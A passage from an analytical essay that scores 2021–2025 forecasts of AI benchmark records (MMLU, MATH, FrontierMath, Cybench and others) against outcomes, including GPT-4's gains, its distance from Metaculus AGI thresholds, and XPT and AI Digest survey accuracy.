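| Hypermind, 2021 | June 2022 | 12.7% | under 5% | 57.1% | under 5% |
| Hypermind, summer 2022 | June 2023 | 64.1% | under 50% | 72.5% | close to 0% |
| Metaculus, 17 July 2022 | June 2023 | 74% | over 50% | about 82% | a little over a third |
| Steinhardt, 17 July 2022 | June 2023 | 73% | 59% | 82% | 34% |
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | June 2024 | – | 9% | – | 7% |
| XPT experts, 2022 | June 2024 | 80% | 21% | – | 25% |

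Steinhardt judged that Metaculus had done slightly better than he had. Its forecasts were a little higher than his on both benchmarks, and he had underestimated MMLU by more than he overestimated MATH.

Hypermind's users did well on MATH but expected the MMLU record to rise by only 5 points, when it rose by 19. Google's Flan-PaLM passed their median MMLU forecast in October 2022 with 75.2%, five months before GPT-4 came out. One participant thought that the traders on Hypermind were less well informed, and that seeing the current record plotted beside the question may have pulled their forecasts down. The participant also wondered whether some of the forecasts were left over from 2021. The prizes gave people little reason to update them.

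Metaculus's own scores for these questions are harder to interpret because they average over the whole time a question was open. The Metaculus question *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset* shows a Baseline score of 49.4 for the MMLU forecast, far above the median of 14 for questions with numbers or dates, but part of that score must come from the months after OpenAI had published the answer. The MATH forecast scored only 7.1. An undated reading on the Metaculus question *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset*, probably from near the deadline, shows the middle half of the forecast running from 70.7% to 79.5%. The result was just below that range, so Metaculus users had by then become slightly too optimistic about MATH.

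### What GPT-4 contributed to the two records

GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, 11 points above the previous record. OpenAI gave the model five example questions in each subject but did not ask it to reason in writing or let it look anything up, though researchers already knew that both could raise scores.

GPT-4 did not set a record on MATH when it came out. OpenAI's technical report leaves MATH out of its main table of benchmark results, but OpenAI later reported that the March 2023 release scored 42.5%, about eight points below Minerva's 50.3%. Minerva's score came from voting among many answers, however. When each model gave a single answer, Minerva scored about 33%, roughly nine points below GPT-4.

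The record of 69.6% came from *Let's Verify Step by Step* by Lightman and colleagues, a team at OpenAI. They had GPT-4 write step-by-step solutions to practice problems, kept the ones that reached the right answer, and trained the model on those. They meant this only to teach it a tidy format. Steinhardt guessed that it had also made the model better at mathematics, since other researchers had seen a gain of eight points from a similar technique on easier problems. His estimate of where the improvement over Minerva came from was:

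| Source | Points |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 had a better balance of size and training data than Minerva | +4 |
| GPT-4 was larger | +5 |
| GPT-4 had more training data | +2 |
| Further training on its own correct solutions | +8 |
| Less additional training on mathematics than Minerva had | −1 |

These add up to 18 of the 19 points. They are guesses, because OpenAI has published neither GPT-4's size nor its training data. If they are about right, a little over half of the gain came from GPT-4 itself and the rest from the additional training.

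In the same paper, Lightman and colleagues also trained a model to check each step of a solution and used it to choose the best of many attempts, which added roughly ten points. This result did not count because the training data included some of the test problems, which the contest's rules forbid. If it had counted, the record would have been about 80%, at around the 69th percentile of Steinhardt's forecast instead of the 41st. In August 2023, after the deadline, other researchers reported 84.3% with a version of GPT-4 that could write and run programs. Forecasters disagreed about whether that should count, since many contests ban calculators and a program can try every possible answer.

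Without GPT-4 or a similar model from another lab, the 2022 forecasts would have looked much too high. The MMLU record would have stayed at 75.2%, around Steinhardt's 21st percentile, and the MATH record at 50.3%, below his 10th. He and the Metaculus community had expected at least one large improvement within the year, and GPT-4 was that improvement, though another lab might have produced one if OpenAI had not.

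### Surprising in 2021, expected in 2022

Forecasters in 2021 expected the MMLU record to rise by about seven points in ten months. At that pace, it would have reached about 66% by June 2023, 20 points below GPT-4's score. They forecast a score of 21% on MATH for June 2023, which was 49 points too low.

The Metaculus community's July 2022 forecasts were off by about four points on each benchmark. Much of the improvement came from starting at a higher score. But a forecaster who assumed that the June 2022 records would stand for another year would have been off by 19 points on each, so the community had also learnt to expect rapid progress.

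GPT-4 reached its MMLU score about a year earlier than Metaculus forecasters expected. In July 2022 their median forecasts were about 82% for June 2023, 88% for June 2024 and 93% for June 2025. A straight line between the first two forecasts reaches GPT-4's score of 86.4% in about March 2024, and OpenAI published that score in March 2023.

Leaked information is unlikely to explain how close these forecasts came. One participant in both Hypermind and the XPT did not answer the MMLU questions because they had known GPT-4's score for many months before the public did. Such knowledge could have affected forecasts made later in 2022, but Steinhardt recorded his own forecast and the community's in mid-July, before OpenAI finished training the model in August.

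People who forecast the scores well could still find the model surprising. In 2023 Planned Obsolescence reported that GPT-4's programming and reasoning surprised many researchers, even after they had used the free version of ChatGPT. An MMLU score does not show how useful a model will be for writing software. This may help explain why the date on Metaculus's weak AGI question moved up to two years earlier around GPT-4's release, although Metaculus users had given such a score a reasonable chance months before. Another possible reason is that the forecasters were different people, since only 45 answered the MMLU question while hundreds forecast the AGI dates.

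### How near GPT-4 came to the AGI questions' thresholds

Three of the tests in Metaculus's AGI questions have a numerical threshold that OpenAI's technical report allows a reader to check directly.

| Test | Threshold | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande (weak question) | 90% | 87.5% |
| SAT mathematics (weak question) | 600 out of 800 | 700 out of 800 |
| MMLU average (strong question) | 90% | 86.4% |

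GPT-4 scored well above the SAT threshold, at about the 89th percentile of test takers according to OpenAI. It might not have passed Metaculus's version, because the weak question requires the system to read images of the exam pages, whereas OpenAI supplied images only for questions that contained them.

To reach 90%, GPT-4 would have needed to eliminate a fifth of its errors on WinoGrande and about a quarter on MMLU. Its MMLU average of 86.4% could also include several subjects below 75%, the minimum for each subject in the strong question.

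GPT-4 was much further from the strong question's programming threshold, which requires solving 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS on the first attempt. OpenAI did not report a score on APPS, but it tested GPT-4 on recent problems from LeetCode, a site where people practise for programming interviews. GPT-4 solved 31 of 41 easy problems, 21 of 80 medium ones and 3 of 45 hard ones. If APPS problems are about as hard as LeetCode's medium ones, GPT-4 would have solved roughly a quarter of them.

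GPT-4's scores give no information about the Turing tests, the video game or the model car. They were also less informative about the MMLU threshold than they may appear, because Metaculus users had already expected in July 2022 that the record would pass 90% between mid-2024 and mid-2025. Someone forecasting the strong question that summer had no reason to think that MMLU would be the test that delayed AGI. GPT-4 made it more likely that a model would pass the threshold about a year earlier, but that brings the AGI date forward only if the other tests don't take longer.

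### The XPT forecasts, scored in 2025

*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, scores the 38 of the XPT's 172 questions that could be scored by mid-2025. Four of them concern AI. Participants had forecast the record scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY (a test of answering questions about long passages), and the year in which AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

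| Outcome | Chance given by superforecasters | Chance given by experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH record | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU record | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY record | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups gave every outcome less than an even chance. If the four outcomes were independent and each figure is the chance of progress at least that fast, the figures can be combined with Fisher's method, a standard way of combining such probabilities. Well-calibrated forecasters would then be this far off less than 1% of the time with the superforecasters' figures and about 13% of the time with the experts'. The experts could therefore have been unlucky. The superforecasters were probably too pessimistic about AI, but the evidence is weaker than the calculation suggests, because better language models contributed to all four outcomes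 and so the outcomes were not fully independent.

The two groups started with different information. At the first stage of the tournament, around July 2022, the superforecasters' 95th percentile forecast for the MATH benchmark in June 2024 was 55%, only about five points above the score Minerva had just reached. Most of them had evidently not heard of Minerva. By the final stage, around October, one participant was citing Steinhardt's first results as "a warning to not underestimate future progress".

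The experts' median forecast for MATH was 80%, almost the same as Steinhardt's 80.7% for that date. Their 95th percentile was 95%, compared with his 97.5%. He thought the experts understood the subject but had less practice in making their ranges wide enough.

In the same tournament, forecasters were far too optimistic about climate technology. The superforecasters expected green hydrogen to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. So although they underestimated AI, they did not underestimate new technology in general. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The typical individual did worse than a simple rule that extended the current trend, though such rules do well on slow changes and unlikely events, which many of the questions were about.

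Even people who noticed Minerva changed their forecasts too little. In the summer of 2022, the Metaculus forecast for an AI winning an Olympiad gold medal moved from about ten years away to about seven, or roughly 2029, but AI systems did it in three years.

Forecasters may have underestimated the resources going into AI as well as the results. Both XPT groups expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost between about $100 million and $180 million. The experts' initial estimate was much higher, but they lowered it after talking to the superforecasters. In 2023, Planned Obsolescence predicted a run costing more than $1 billion by 2025. People who expect smaller training budgets will usually expect smaller gains on benchmarks too.

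### Forecasts for 2025

A more recent group's forecasts were much closer. In an AI Digest survey around the start of 2025, 421 people forecast the best scores on five benchmarks at the end of that year. Epoch AI published a review of the results in 2026.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | open-ended machine learning tasks (a human expert scores 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
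| SWE-bench Verified | fixing real software problems | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | hacking competitions | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | using a computer for simple tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasts were almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. The FrontierMath forecast is the most impressive, since the record rose from 2% to 24% when OpenAI announced its o3 model around the time the survey opened.

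The Cybench forecast was 20 points too low. Many respondents thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test, because these would draw attention to the danger. Others argued that the test was hard, and did not extrapolate its trend. The SWE-bench Verified forecast was too high, and Epoch AI could not fully explain why. It doubted that faulty problems had held scores down, because it put the error rate at 5% to 10%. But OpenAI's February 2026 audit found faulty tests in at least 59.4% of the 138 problems it examined. Those faulty problems make up about 16% of the whole benchmark, so the highest achievable score may have been lower than the forecasters assumed.

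AI Digest's forecasters were mostly not the people who made the 2021 and 2022 forecasts, so these results do not show that the earlier forecasters learnt from their mistakes. AI Digest recruited its forecasters through its newsletter and posts on X, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030, 17 years earlier than AI researchers predicted in 2023. They were also forecasting only a year ahead, whereas the XPT's participants were forecasting nearly two years ahead.

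Even this group underestimated AI companies' revenue. It expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from an out-of-date starting figure in the survey. Epoch AI calculated that with the right figure, $6.4 billion, and an assumption that revenue would triple, the forecast would still have been only $19.2 billion.

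Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 gave higher forecasts for benchmarks such as FrontierMath than those who expected it later. Those who expected it later were slightly more accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant. Some people expect AGI late because they expect slow progress on benchmarks, and others because they think benchmark scores are a poor measure of how close AGI is. A year of scores can count against the first view but cannot test the second.
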